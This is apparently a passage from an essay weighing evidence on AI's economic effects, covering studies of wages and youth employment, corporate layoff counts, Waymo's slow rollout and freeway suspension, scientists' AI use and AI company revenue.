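The most careful study of pay comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked survey answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours up to December 2024. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots ought to matter most, including software developers, journalists and customer-support staff. They then compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's launch:

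effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

The subtraction removes anything that happened to both groups, such as a general pay rise. The remaining difference was almost exactly zero, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day.

The work itself did change. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that 43% of workers in these occupations had employers who encouraged chatbots and 6% had employers who banned them. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. Most people who saved time spent it on other work. Adopters were somewhat more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the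 average.

The finding on pay is less surprising than it sounds. If chatbots saved 3% of people's time and employers passed on half the gain, pay would rise by 1.5%, which the study can't distinguish from zero. Its method also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share, and its records end in 2024, before agents could do much.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has newer data and a more worrying result, although it found no widespread loss of jobs. It used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees up to June 2026. Employment in the sample had grown 6% since November 2022, but only 4% in the occupations most exposed to AI.

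Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than firing them, and the declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

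Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown AI to be the cause. Some of the gap predates ChatGPT. It narrows when they account for differences in education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens one of the main rival explanations, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

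In their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, the fall should have been larger there. By contrast, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment in the United States fell at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. But they identified adopters from the firms' job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that advertisements reliably show who uses AI. AI probably explains part of the American gap by now, but nobody has shown how much.

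Most firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok cites a Census Bureau question, asked in the winter of 2025–26, about how AI had affected employment at each firm over the previous six months. Of the firms, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Only about 18% of firms were using AI, so as many as a quarter of those users may have seen some change, but increases were about as common as decreases.

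Layoffs are also a weak signal. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people a month whom employers in the country lay off or dismiss. In a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, announced job cuts attributed to AI peaked at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October. Neither count includes firms that stop recruiting graduates without announcing it, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the change. Goldman Sachs thinks the wave of layoffs is only delayed, as Lichtenberg reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

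In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but nothing on that scale has begun.

### Waymo after the technology worked

Driverless cars show how long a rollout can take once a technology works. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars, and in 2020 the company opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), at least double its figure in April 2025. Uber's customers took about 38 million trips a day in late 2025, including deliveries, which is roughly Waymo's weekly total every twenty minutes.

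Regulatory and technical problems have held back Waymo's driverless cars despite their good average safety record. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them for a fault it couldn't yet fix, as Carscoops reported.

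Waymo's cars share their software, so a regulator who sees one make a dangerous mistake has reason to worry about all of them. When a person drives into a closed road, the police only have to deal with that person. Copying one driver thousands of times makes it cheap to expand, but one fault can then take a whole fleet off the freeway.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Scientists can start using AI without a regulator's permission, and many have. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, about three times the share among American employees in general. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week.

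Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. This is what the economists' weak links would look like in a laboratory. The extra hypotheses are still useful, because a team that can run ten experiments a year would rather choose them from a hundred hypotheses than from twenty. But until someone finds a way to run more experiments, AI helps only by improving that choice.

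The seven-hour figure may be unreliable, because Google sells AI and the programmers METR studied thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The growing backlogs are harder to attribute to bias in AI's favor.

### What the averages hide

Insiders can fairly object that national averages hide what is happening in software. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrink. If other industries are only a few years behind, the averages will soon look very different. But software firms were able to go first because they have advantages, such as needing few licences, that hospitals and builders lack, so hospitals and builders will probably take longer.

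Revenue is in some ways better evidence of adoption than a survey, because customers have to think the product is worth paying for. Anthropic's funding announcements put its annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025, more than $5 billion that August and $14 billion in February 2026. Hardly any company that size has grown so fast. But $14 billion, some of which came from abroad, is only about 0.04% of America's GDP of about $33 trillion. Another fourteenfold increase would bring it to about 0.6%, which would be hard to overlook. Not every AI company is growing that fast. Fortune wrote in December that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was reportedly stagnating.

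Revenue can understate or overstate AI's spread, since a firm that pays $200 for a tool may gain thousands from it or may be running a trial that it will later cancel. Investment in AI is an even worse guide because it reflects how much adoption investors expect, and they may be wrong. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, and Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend. So far, these added jobs are more visible than any office jobs lost to AI.

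Slow uptake of chatbots may also be weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet, especially if, as Newman suggested, a capable enough AI could fit into existing jobs. *AI 2027* also predicts that the wider economy will look much the same until superintelligence arrives. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is therefore roughly what both sides would have predicted, so it doesn't help us judge which of them is right about 2030.

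Waymo comes closest to testing Newman's suggestion, because its cars already do a taxi driver's whole job and passengers need no training to use them. Six years after the public launch, they still account for a tiny share of traffic. But Waymo has to buy and maintain a car for every driver it adds, and its mistakes can kill people. An AI accountant would have neither problem, though it would still need clients to trust it and someone to be liable for its errors. It would probably spread much faster than Waymo has but much more slowly than ChatGPT did.
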